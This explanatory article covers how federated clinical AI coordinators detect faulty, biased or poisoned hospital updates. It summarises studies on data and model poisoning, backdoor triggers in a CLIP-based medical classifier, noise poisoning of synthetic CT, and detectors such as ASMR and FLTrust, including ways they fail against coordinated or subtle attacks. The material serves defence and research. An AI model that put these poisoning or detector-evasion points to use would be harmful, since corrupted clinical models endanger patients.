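# Auditing Hospital Model Updates in Federated Clinical AI: Anomalies, Bias and Poisoning

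## How hospitals train a shared model and what the coordinator sees

In federated learning, several institutions train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. In medicine the institutions are mostly hospitals, and the model might outline a tumour on a scan or predict which patients will miss out on a treatment. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends a central coordinator only an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The coordinator combines the updates into one shared model and sends it back to the hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Hospitals have adopted the method because law or contract often forbids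 them to pool their records.

The drawback is that the coordinator cannot inspect the data or training behind each hospital's update. A hospital may have mislabelled its scans, may treat very few patients from some group, or may employ someone who wants the model to fail. The coordinator has to detect these problems from the updates and whatever else the hospital reports.

### One round of training

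Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the coordinator sends every hospital the current shared model and a training program. At each hospital, the program takes a small batch of patients, compares the model's predictions with the diagnoses on file, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until it has gone through the local data an agreed number of times. The hospital then subtracts the parameters it received from the final ones and sends the difference, called its update, to the coordinator, along with the number of patients it trained on. The coordinator combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model, and begins the next round.

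The formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan and colleagues:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of hospitals and $k$ stands for any one of them. Hospital $k$ trained on $n_k$ patients, and $n$ is the total over all hospitals. The shared model at the start of round $t$ is $w_t$, a long list of parameters; $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list that hospital $k$ reached by training from $w_t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to 1, the coordinator gets the same result by averaging the updates and adding the average to the old model:

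$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

Some systems therefore send whole models and others send differences. The coordinator knows $w_t$ and can turn either into the other.

For example, three hospitals might train a shared model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. One of the parameters they send updates for is the weight the model gives to a visible chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out.

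| Hospital | Patients ($n_k$) | Share ($n_k/n$) | Update ($\Delta_k$) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.16 |

The coordinator raises the weight by 0.16. A plain average of the three updates would have raised it by 0.23, so weighting by patients reduces hospital C's influence, though C still accounts for a quarter of the increase with a tenth of the patients. The patient numbers matter as much as the updates, and the coordinator relies on the hospitals to report them accurately. If C had reported 1,000 patients instead of 100, the weighted average would have been 0.27.

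Real image models spread a preference like the one for chest drains over a great many parameters. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370. *FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a federated model with only 29 parameters to predict which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, will not receive the treatment that guidelines recommend. The two participants were the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, with 4,887 patients, and Boston Medical Center, with 261. Staff moved the parameter files by hand through a private repository, and three rounds took about half an hour.

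Weighting by patient numbers gave Boston about 5% of the weight in the average, and the shared model behaved almost exactly like the VA's own. The team then repeated the first round's averaging with equal weights and compared the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. On Boston's patients, the AUC was 0.70 with equal weights and 0.68 with the original weights. With so few Boston patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

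### What reaches the coordinator

*FedMann* sits near the minimum. Only parameters and patient counts crossed between the sites, and each site kept its test results in local logs. FLIP, a platform that Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, ran between Britain and Thailand on synthetic X-rays, lets rather more out: updates, counts of matching patients, summary metrics for every round, and execution logs. A coordinator can normally expect some or all of the following:

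- an update from each hospital in each round;
- the number of patients behind it, as the hospital reports it;
- the timing of each hospital's work, including failures and late arrivals;
- summary metrics, such as the error or AUC that the hospital computed on its own patients;
- in some federations, a small reference dataset of the coordinator's own, on which it can try out the shared model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list tests on standard central datasets as one ordinary way to evaluate a model after training.

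Most of these, including timing, are weaker evidence than they look. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a two-site federation for children's radiotherapy in which firewalls stopped the German and Dutch sites from connecting directly. The German site uploaded its parameters to a cloud folder, and a stand-in program on the Dutch network fetched them and passed them to the coordinator. A late update there might mean only that a file transfer was slow.

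Summary metrics have a more serious flaw, which is that each hospital tests the model on its own data. In the Cancer AI Alliance, a federation of four American cancer centres, each centre trains on roughly 70% of its data and tests the model on the other 30%, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. This split guards against a model that has merely memorised its training patients, but not against a labelling error that runs through the whole archive. The same error is in both parts of the data, so the model scores well for reproducing it.

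The coordinator cannot see the patient records, the labels, or how each hospital prepared its data. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe a transposed preprocessing chain that fed their model sideways radiographs. Every reported metric dropped, but no error message appeared. Comparing hospitals would probably not have exposed the error, because this kind of preprocessing is part of the application that every site runs.

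*FedMann* also required a lot of local data preparation. The VA took treatment dates from structured pharmacy records, while Boston supplemented an extract from its record system with doctors' notes. Boston staff removed duplicates by hand from about 800 candidate records. A program for extracting chromosome findings failed, so the team dropped those findings from the model. A coordinator with 29 numbers and two patient counts could not have reconstructed any of these steps. The only automatic check before averaging confirmed that the parameter names matched at both sites, which can detect a scrambled file but few other problems.

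Because updates can leak information about patients, some federations encrypt each hospital's update so that the coordinator sees only the sum.

### Why the updates disagree

Hospitals' updates differ even when every hospital trains the model correctly, because their data differ. McMahan and colleagues define this condition using the model's average error. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error of model $w$ on hospital $k$'s patients and $f(w)$ its average error on all hospitals' patients. If patients were assigned to hospitals at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ on average. When this doesn't hold, the data are heterogeneous ("non-IID" in technical papers), and $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily poor approximation of $f$. A change to the model that reduces error at one hospital can then have no effect at another, or increase error there.

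The two *FedMann* sites show how much hospitals' patients can differ. VA patients were 96.3% male, compared with 58.6% in Boston. Among VA patients, 32.3% smoked and 59.7% were non-Hispanic White, compared with 8.8% and 22.2% in Boston. More than a fifth of VA patients lived over 125 km from the hospital, compared with under 1% in Boston. Yet similar shares of patients missed the recommended treatment, 28.1% at the VA and 23.0% in Boston, so a coordinator who saw only outcome rates would have thought the two populations were nearly alike. Hospitals also buy different scanners, code diagnoses differently, and can have very different patient numbers, which varied by a factor of nearly twenty between these two sites.

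More training does not necessarily improve the shared model at every site. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 study with three real sites, ran 50 rounds of training, and the later rounds improved the model at some sites but made it worse at others. When the team tried more than one pass over the local data per round, performance fell abruptly. They thought this might be because the averaging rule is sensitive to heterogeneous data.

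Phones also hold heterogeneous data, but overseeing a federation of them is a different problem. According to Avent and colleagues, a coordinator of phones typically picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from a population of a million to ten billion. It cannot address a particular phone, will probably never hear from the same one again in that task, and expects 5% or more to drop out mid-round. A federation of organisations has two to a hundred members, each known by name. *Motley* (2022), a benchmark suite, sets participation in each round at 100% of organisations and 0.1% to 1% of phones.

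McMahan and colleagues counted anonymity as an advantage. Averaging does not depend on who sent each update, so phones could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. For an auditor of hospitals, though, the sender's name is among the most useful information. After 50 rounds the coordinator holds 50 updates from each hospital and can compare any of them with that hospital's earlier ones. It can also call the hospital to ask about an update. But it has few hospitals to compare with one another. Among ten thousand phones, a strange update stands out against a well-defined norm, whereas in a federation of three, hospital C supplies a third of the evidence of what is normal.

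### Faults, unequal performance and poisoning

An overseer is looking for three different things. Avent and colleagues treat them as separate research problems, and each calls for a different response.

An honest fault is an unintended mistake, such as sideways images, wrong labels or a corrupted file. The hospital fixes it and trains again. Unequal performance means that the shared model serves one group of patients worse than another, for instance by missing more of their diagnoses. The difference between the two groups' error rates is called the group gap. It can arise even when every record is correct and every program works, in which case the remedy is to change the training method or find more patients from the worse-served group. In deliberate poisoning, an attacker sabotages the model by corrupting the records or labels on which a hospital trains (data poisoning) or by altering the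 update before it leaves the hospital (model poisoning). The coordinator will want to exclude that source and investigate.

The three can look the same from outside the hospital. Hospital C's update raised the weight on chest drains by 0.40, while A's raised it by only 0.10. The first possible explanation is an honest fault at C. Its labelling script, which takes diagnoses from radiologists' reports, might have been attaching each report to the patient's next film since a software change, instead of to the one the radiologist read. By the next film the patient has a drain, so films of an untreated collapse are labelled normal and the model learns to use the drain as a sign of collapse.

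Now suppose instead that C's data are flawless and C is a referral centre, whose patients arrive by transfer with the drain already in place. For those patients, a drain is an excellent sign of a collapsed lung. But A and B see people, many of them young adults, who walk into the emergency department with a lung that has collapsed on its own. A model that relies on the drain will miss these cases more often, which creates an age gap in missed cases at A and B even though neither hospital caused it.

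Or someone at C might have relabelled the archive's untreated collapses as normal so that the finished model will miss them.

In each case the coordinator receives the same 0.40 and count of 100 patients. C's own test results look good every time, because the test films come from the same archive with the same labels. If the coordinator had a reference dataset with enough untreated collapses, it would see the shared model missing them, but somebody would still have to look at the films in hospital C to find out why.

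### From simulation to working federations

This difficulty does not arise in most research on clinical federated learning, because no real hospital took part in the training. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 studies and counted 25 real-world deployments, or 3.2%. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, puts the share at 13% of the studies it covered. The reviews drew on different pools of papers, so comparing their figures reveals little about progress.

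The rest are simulations, in which one team holds all the data and divides it among simulated hospitals. These can outnumber the hospitals that supplied the data. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) describes a brain tumour study that raised its number of participating institutions from 50 to 100, using a public collection of scans from 13. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes that every paper state its place on a scale from 0 to 5. Real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their own data and share only updates. The distinction matters for auditing because experimenters running a simulation know which hospital is the attacker and can open any record to check a verdict, while a coordinator at level 3 can't do either.

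*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, another 2026 review, found that nine of its 22 studies used real data from multiple sites. It found no formal analysis by patient subgroup in any of them.

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes FeTS, the largest working example of federated training, which trained a tumour-outlining model on 6,314 cases from 71 sites across six continents. Germany's RACOON network has equipment in all 38 university hospitals, but Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that its published federated training used 582 lung scans from six of them.

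The Cancer AI Alliance opened its platform in October 2025 with eight projects and data from more than a million patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported. One project, at Fred Hutch, is developing a model to identify the patients who most need early radiation for cancer in their bones. In March 2026, its leader still hoped to have the model running within a few months. A federation can be running well before its models are ready for clinical use. At the usual cut-off of 50% probability, the *FedMann* model flagged 16% of the Boston patients who did not receive the recommended treatment, and its developers present it as a test of feasibility.

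## How faulty or malicious updates damage the shared model

Under FedAvg, a hospital's pull on the shared model depends on its patient count and on the size of its update. Inflating the patient count gets a hospital only so far. If hospital C in the chest-drain example had claimed a billion patients, its share of the average would have come close to 1, and the weight on drains would have risen by C's own 0.40 instead of 0.16. The size of the update has no such ceiling. Hospitals A and B contribute 0.12 between them, and C contributes a tenth of whatever number it sends:

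$$\text{change in the weight on drains} = 0.12 + 0.1 \times \Delta_C$$

Suppose a faulty export script at C multiplies every number by 1,000. C then sends 400, the weight rises by 40.12, and the model loses what it learned about drains from A and B.

Giving C a smaller share doesn't solve the problem, because a larger update would then do the same damage. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a rule that multiplies each update by a weight and adds up the results cannot tolerate even one Byzantine participant. A Byzantine participant is one whose update may be arbitrary, through a fault or malice. Whatever the others send, its update could produce any outcome.

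A hospital that runs the training program as supplied would not normally send an update of 400, because the program moves each parameter in small steps. This limits data poisoning but not model poisoning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference in a simulated federation of phones that learned to read handwriting. When 0.1% of the participants poisoned their data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. When 0.01% poisoned their updates directly, it fell to 73.4%.

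Huge updates are also the easiest to notice. An attacker can instead send updates that resemble those from honest hospitals. This works more slowly, but small changes in the same direction add up over many rounds.

### What each fault or attack does

Labelling errors do the most harm when they are consistent. If C's script attached reports to films at random, the errors would pull the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out. If it labels every untreated collapse as normal, the errors all push the parameters the same way, and the model learns to miss untreated collapses. The wrong labels also contradict what the shared model has learned from the other hospitals, so C's training error goes up and its updates get larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that training error and update size both rise with the number of flipped labels.

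An attacker can also leave the labels correct and make subtle changes to the images. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, call this clean-label poisoning and consider it harder to detect than wrong labels, which visibly don't match their images. The coordinator can't check for such mismatches, however, because it sees neither the images nor the labels.

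A scanner or preprocessing fault corrupts the images but leaves the labels correct, as with the sideways radiographs in FLIP. If the fault begins partway through training, the hospital's test scores will probably drop, and its updates will probably change abruptly between rounds. If the scanner was miscalibrated from the start, the coordinator has no updates from before the fault to compare with.

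Other problems arise in the update itself. An update with its signs reversed pushes every parameter in the direction that increases the error. If C sent −0.40, the weight on drains would rise by 0.08, half as much as before, and C's update would point away from the other two. Random noise, which has no particular direction, slows training in small amounts and ruins the model in large amounts.

A hospital may also return the model almost unchanged, because its training job crashed or because it wants the finished model without contributing to it. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list the deliberate version as free riding. FedAvg counts an update of zero at full weight, so if C sent zero, the rise would shrink from 0.16 to 0.12.

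An untargeted attack makes the model worse on inputs of every kind. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (2025) reports such attacks on a model for heart traces (ECGs), trained with a variant of federated learning in which the coordinator runs part of the model. Accuracy fell from 88.87% to 33.87% with the largest share of malicious participants. Testing such a model will reveal a problem but not its cause because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a detector cannot distinguish an untargeted attack from an arbitrary system failure.

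Targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs, lowered accuracy much less in the ECG experiments, and the team rated them less successful. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of their success, because a targeted attacker wants it to stay high. If untreated collapses make up 2% of the test films, a model that misses all of them loses at most two percentage points of accuracy.

A backdoor is harder still to find, because the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two types. An artificial backdoor responds to a mark added to the image, so the attacker needs access to the images at the hospital that uses the model. A semantic backdoor responds to something that some images already contain. In medicine, that could be a particular type of pacemaker or the look of one manufacturer's scans, and nobody would have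 to alter the image. Ordinary test results barely change in either case. If the trigger is common in one group of patients, the damage can also look like an ordinary performance gap between groups.

### Backdoors in a vision-language model

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a vision-language model, which classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions. They started from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept its image-reading part fixed, and five simulated hospitals trained only the final classifier for 50 rounds on three public collections of medical images: colon tissue under the microscope (PathMNIST, nine classes), kidney cells (TissueMNIST, eight) and organs on CT scans (OrganAMNIST, eleven). At each hospital, one class made up most of the data.

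The team compared FedAvg with three variants. FedProx penalises local models that move far from the shared model. In FedBN, each hospital keeps its own normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In FedPer, each hospital keeps its own final classifier. The ranges in the table cover three attack strengths.

| Images | Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
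|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | FedAvg | 84.7 | 18.7 | 99.9 |
| PathMNIST | FedProx | 75.5 | 76.0–76.3 | 50.7–56.0 |
| PathMNIST | FedBN | 72.9 | 37.3–41.5 | 49.1–65.8 |
| PathMNIST | FedPer | 75.8 | 82.2–83.0 | 9.4–11.4 |
| TissueMNIST | FedAvg | 59.0 | 32.1 | 100 |
| TissueMNIST | FedProx | 46.0 | 43.5–45.0 | over 99.8 |
| TissueMNIST | FedBN | 41.7 | 41.2–41.9 | 97.0–99.7 |
| TissueMNIST | FedPer | 46.0 | 32.1 | 100 |
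| OrganAMNIST | FedAvg | 90.1 | 33.2 | 70.8 |
| OrganAMNIST | FedProx | 76.1 | 60.7–65.3 | 41.0–50.2 |
| OrganAMNIST | FedBN | 72.9 | 44.7–45.3 | 47.9–59.2 |
| OrganAMNIST | FedPer | 40.8 | 32.7–40.6 | 0 |

The highest success rates under FedAvg, 99.93% on PathMNIST and 100% on TissueMNIST, are poor examples of a hidden backdoor, because accuracy on ordinary images also collapsed, which a coordinator with even a small set of test images would notice. The model was probably giving nearly the same answer to every image. If that answer is the one the attacker wanted, the attack counts as successful on every triggered image even if the model never learned the trigger. This would also explain why the FedAvg results are identical at all three attack strengths, and why FedAvg and FedPer end at exactly the same accuracy on TissueMNIST, 32.07%.

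The FedProx results are more worrying. On PathMNIST, accuracy stayed at about 76% while the trigger worked more than half the time. On TissueMNIST, the trigger worked almost every time and accuracy fell by less than three points, although that model had already been right less than half the time.

Under FedPer, the trigger worked on 9% to 11% of PathMNIST images, about what random guessing among nine classes would give. The 100% on TissueMNIST is hard to explain, because the image-reading part was fixed and each classifier stayed at its own hospital. That left nothing to average and no obvious way for the poison to spread. The paper doesn't report how many hospitals or images were poisoned, so it doesn't show how many an attacker would need.

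### Noise in synthetic CT

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns an MRI scan of the head into a synthetic CT scan. Radiotherapy planners need CT values to calculate doses, and a synthetic scan spares the patient a real one. Four centres (A to D), with 79 patients between them, took part in all 20 rounds of training. A fifth (E), with 23 patients, was used only for testing. The researchers ran the federation themselves with data from the five centres.

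They poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into its MRI and CT scans. At 10% the scans were still mostly intact, and at 100% they were pure noise. The table shows the resulting error on patients from centre E, whose data was not used in training. The error is in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. They trained the model with FedAvg and the FedProx penalty.

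| Poisoned centre | Patients | Error at E, 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| A | 15 | 111 | 122 | 192 |
| B | 14 | 104 | 117 | 223 |
| C | 21 | 119 | 180 | 624 |
| D | 29 | 121 | 207 | 787 |

Pure noise from any one centre made the model useless for everyone. Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater damage from centres C and D to their larger datasets. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because C had 1.4 times as many patients as A but caused more than three times as much error.

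The results at 10% noise matter more for an auditor. Some errors rose by a few HU and others fell. When B was the poisoned centre, the model did slightly better at E than with no poisoning. The largest increase was about 16 HU, at centre B when D's scans were noisy. Even without poisoning, centres differed by much more, with errors of 69 HU at D and 119 HU at B. Results also vary between runs. The error at centre A was 87 HU in the unpoisoned baseline and 92 HU when B's scans had 10% noise, but elsewhere the paper reports 93 HU for A with no poisoning.

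The team concluded that noise at this level may be indistinguishable from natural differences between centres. They inferred this from the errors of the finished models and did not try to identify the poisoned updates, so a detector might still find them. A robust aggregation rule repaired most of the damage from heavy noise but had no consistent advantage at 10%.

An error of this kind could reach patients. According to Raggio and colleagues, routine quality checks mostly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible, and a scan can pass even if its HU values are slightly wrong throughout. The dose calculation would then use those values.

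### How few poisoned records are enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) reviews 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. In these studies, 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model, usually with an attack success rate of at least 60%. For image classifiers, the success rate ranged from 65% to 95%.

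They argue that the number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the data. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 training exposures, regardless of how many clean samples there are. A large dataset would then offer little protection. In their example, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 records each, and 250 poisoned records at one hospital make up 0.025% of the total.

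It's less clear that this holds for federated learning. When one organisation trains on pooled data, every poisoned sample acts on the model directly. In a federation of 50 equal hospitals, the samples affect the model only through one hospital's update. They make up 1.25% of that hospital's data, and the coordinator gives its update a fiftieth of the weight. The hospital can send a poisoned update every round, but the other 49 hospitals' updates counteract it. The paper's results table has only one row on federated training, with 250 samples, one malicious participant and a success rate of at least 60%. That row cites *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, which studies training language models to follow instructions, not federated learning. Most of the image results come from standard collections of everyday photographs, though some come from medical datasets.

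Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks on health care. In one, an insider makes a model miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, several hundred people pose as patients and recite scripted histories to AI note-taking software. Others concern operating-room schedules, organ allocation and a commercial model that dozens of hospitals buy. In the federated scenario, 20 to 50 institutions train a pathology model together, and poisoned updates from one compromised institution cause the model to misclassify rare cancers at all of them.

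The paper estimates, from expert judgement, that detection typically takes 6 to 12 months, and more than a year in the federated scenario. Nobody has measured these delays, but they are plausible because rare cancers produce few cases in which to notice a pattern, and privacy rules make it hard to compare patients across hospitals. Even after someone notices a problem, they cannot tell from the shared model which hospital caused it.

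### Would this happen to real hospitals?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that most experiments make attacks too easy. They ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, first under the usual idealised conditions and then under more practical ones. The practical version had 100 participants, of whom between 1% and 10% were malicious, and the coordinator picked 10 participants at random for each round. Participants' data varied, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. Attackers could neither see honest participants' updates nor enlarge their own. The researchers used plain FedAvg with no defence. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because a high figure in the final round can be a fluke.

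Several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets under idealised conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one setting, where ordinary accuracy also collapsed. Three attacks were weak on Texas100, which comes from hospital discharge records, but a fourth remained effective while barely reducing accuracy. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

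These results carry over to hospitals only in part, because Chen and colleagues set out to study federations of phones and similar devices. Much of the protection they found comes from random selection. A device with a one-in-ten chance of selection in each round has a one-in-100,000 chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. A hospital usually takes part in every round, so its probability is close to 1. Over 50 rounds, the device would send 5 updates on average and the hospital would send 50.

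A small federation also helps an attacker. In the four-centre CT federation, one malicious member is 25% of the participants, well above the 10% at which Chen and colleagues stopped testing. In FeTS, which has 71 sites, one malicious site would be 1.4%. Hiding participants' updates from one another also gives less protection in a small federation. In a federation of two that uses a plain average, each hospital can work out the other's update by subtracting its own contribution from the result.

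In experiments on federations of institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective, even against a plain average. The synthetic CT study is a counterexample, since corrupted scans at one centre were enough to ruin the model. But the two teams ran different tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues flipped labels in standard classification tasks, while the most destructive CT attack replaced whole scans with noise, which anyone at the poisoned centre would have seen on opening a file.

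They also judged model poisoning unlikely in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This argument is reasonable for hospitals as institutions but weaker for individuals. Abtahi et al. point out that radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators can all alter training data in the course of their normal work. A contract gives the federation's coordinator someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing a password.

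Chen and colleagues tabulated the features of 14 federated learning platforms and found only three that list any defence against poisoning: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower. All three offer Krum, a robust aggregation rule, and FedScope and Flower also offer a second rule called Bulyan. The 11 platforms without a listed defence include ones from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Baidu. All 14 support FedAvg and at least one privacy technique, such as encryption or added noise.

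The table leaves out NVIDIA FLARE and Intel's OpenFL, both common in medical imaging, so it may not represent what hospitals use. A listed defence also may not help a small federation. For example, Raggio and colleagues built their federation on Flower but could not use Krum, which needs more than four participants.

None of these studies documents a poisoning of a working clinical federation. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview about the paper, Abtahi answered no when asked whether such attacks are already happening in health care. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few clinical federations exist outside simulations and, if the estimated delays are right, an attack that began this year might not be detected until next year or later. Accidental faults have already happened, as the sideways radiographs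 in FLIP show, so a coordinator who finds a strange update today has more reason to suspect an accidental fault than an attack.

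## Scoring each update for anomalies

The coordinator can look for strange updates with an anomaly detector, a program that scores each update as it arrives. The detector first reduces the update, which may contain millions of numbers, to one or more features, such as its overall size. It then compares these features with a baseline, such as the other hospitals' updates in the same round, the hospital's own earlier updates, or an update the coordinator computes on reference data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the coordinator can leave the update out of the average, reduce its weight, or ask the hospital what happened.

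For this the coordinator has to read individual updates, so the methods need adapting wherever hospitals encrypt them.

### Size, direction and agreement

Suppose the three hospitals training the collapsed-lung model also send an update for a second parameter, the weight on the visible edge of the collapsed lung. Radiologists look for this edge, and training at A and B raises its weight. At C, where the drain is already enough to identify a collapsed lung, training lowers the weight slightly.

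| Hospital | Weight on chest drain | Weight on lung edge | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.41 |

The size is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\lVert \Delta_k \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^2}$$

A size check would catch the export script that multiplied everything by 1,000. It would probably miss C, since 0.41 is close to 0.36.

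Cosine similarity measures whether two updates point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two updates. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions. A and B score 0.96 with each other, but C scores 0.08 with A and 0.34 with B. Multiplying an update by 1,000 doesn't change its cosine similarity to other updates, so detectors often measure size as well.

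A hospital's agreement with the others is the average cosine similarity between its update and theirs, which is 0.52 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.21 for C. A cruder measure is the share of parameters that move in the same direction as in some reference update. C looks odd on both measures, but neither shows why.

### ASMR and the largest gap

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, built a detector for medical images from agreement alone. It begins with the cosine distance between every pair of hospitals, $d(k,j) = 1 - \cos(k,j)$. For each hospital it then computes a density, which is high if the other hospitals are close by:

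$$r_k = \frac{1}{\text{average of } d(k,j) \text{ over all other hospitals } j}$$

The outlier factor compares the others' densities with the hospital's own:

$$\mathrm{OF}_k = \text{average of } \frac{r_j}{r_k} \text{ over all other hospitals } j$$

ASMR sorts the hospitals by outlier factor, finds the largest gap between neighbours in the list, and excludes everyone above it. In the example, the factors are 0.58 for B, 0.99 for A and 1.96 for C. The gap between A and C is the larger one, so ASMR excludes C. The coordinator doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess how many hospitals are faulty. (ASMR compares the full models that hospitals return instead of the differences, but the steps are the same.)

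The test used 100,000 images of colorectal tissue, which the model had to sort into nine types. Konstantin and colleagues divided the training images equally among ten simulated hospitals and trained for twelve rounds. In one version, three hospitals sent a bad update every round. In the other, four hospitals each had a 75% chance of sending one, so the number varied. The bad updates contained added noise, had their signs reversed, or came from training on images with simulated blood cells or grease spots over the tissue. For comparison, the team ran Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. The number to drop must be set in advance, and they chose three.

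| Fault | Bad hospitals per round | Bad updates caught by ASMR (%) | Honest updates excluded by ASMR (%) | Accuracy with ASMR (%) | Accuracy with Multi-Krum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Noise | varies | 100 | 2.4 | 92.5 | 90.2 |
| Reversed signs | 3 | 100 | 0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Reversed signs | varies | 100 | 0 | 93.1 | 13.8 |
| Image artefacts | 3 | 100 | 0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
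| Image artefacts | varies | 100 | 0 | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| Mixture | 3 | 95.6 | 0.6 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Mixture | varies | 98.0 | 4.0 | 90.1 | 79.8 |

When exactly three hospitals sent bad updates, Multi-Krum did as well as ASMR or slightly better. When the number varied, Multi-Krum sometimes let a fourth bad update through, and if the signs were reversed, that was enough to reduce the model's performance almost to chance. ASMR handled both the fixed and the varying number.

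The simulated hospitals were much more alike than real ones, though, because all the images came from the same 86 tissue slides and each hospital received a random share. Konstantin and colleagues call the dataset homogeneous and say mixed data should be tested next.

ASMR also assumes that bad hospitals act independently, so their updates point in scattered directions. It could then in principle work even when most hospitals are bad, because the honest minority still agree with one another. Coordinated attackers would break this assumption, and so could several hospitals that installed the same faulty labelling software, because their updates would be close together and would raise each other's density. FoolsGold, an older detector, instead treats unusually similar updates as a sign of attackers working together (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025, *GShield*). It might therefore flag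 two honest hospitals with similar patients.

Another weakness is that ASMR, as described, excludes at least one hospital in every round, even if all of them are honest, because any list of unequal numbers has a largest gap. The experiments hardly tested this case, since four hospitals each misbehaved 75% of the time and all four behaved in only about one round in 256.

### Comparing updates with the coordinator's own data

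A coordinator with a small reference dataset can train on it for one round and use the resulting update, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, as the baseline. FLTrust does this, as Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, explain. It gives each hospital a trust score, which becomes its weight in the average:

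$$\text{trust}_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the reference. Karami and colleagues argue that this leaves it open to updates with the right direction but an exaggerated size. The coordinator can prevent that by rescaling every update to the size of the reference before averaging, as FLTrust's original design does.

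The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking of A, B and C. If the coordinator's X-rays come mostly from walk-in patients, the reference update might be 0.10 for the drain and 0.40 for the lung edge. A then scores 1.00, B 0.94 and C 0. If the X-rays come from a ward where most patients already have a drain, the reference update might be 0.40 for the drain and 0.10 for the lung edge. A then scores 0.54, B 0.74 and C 0.88. Konstantin and colleagues also object that hospitals often cannot give a coordinator medical images to keep.

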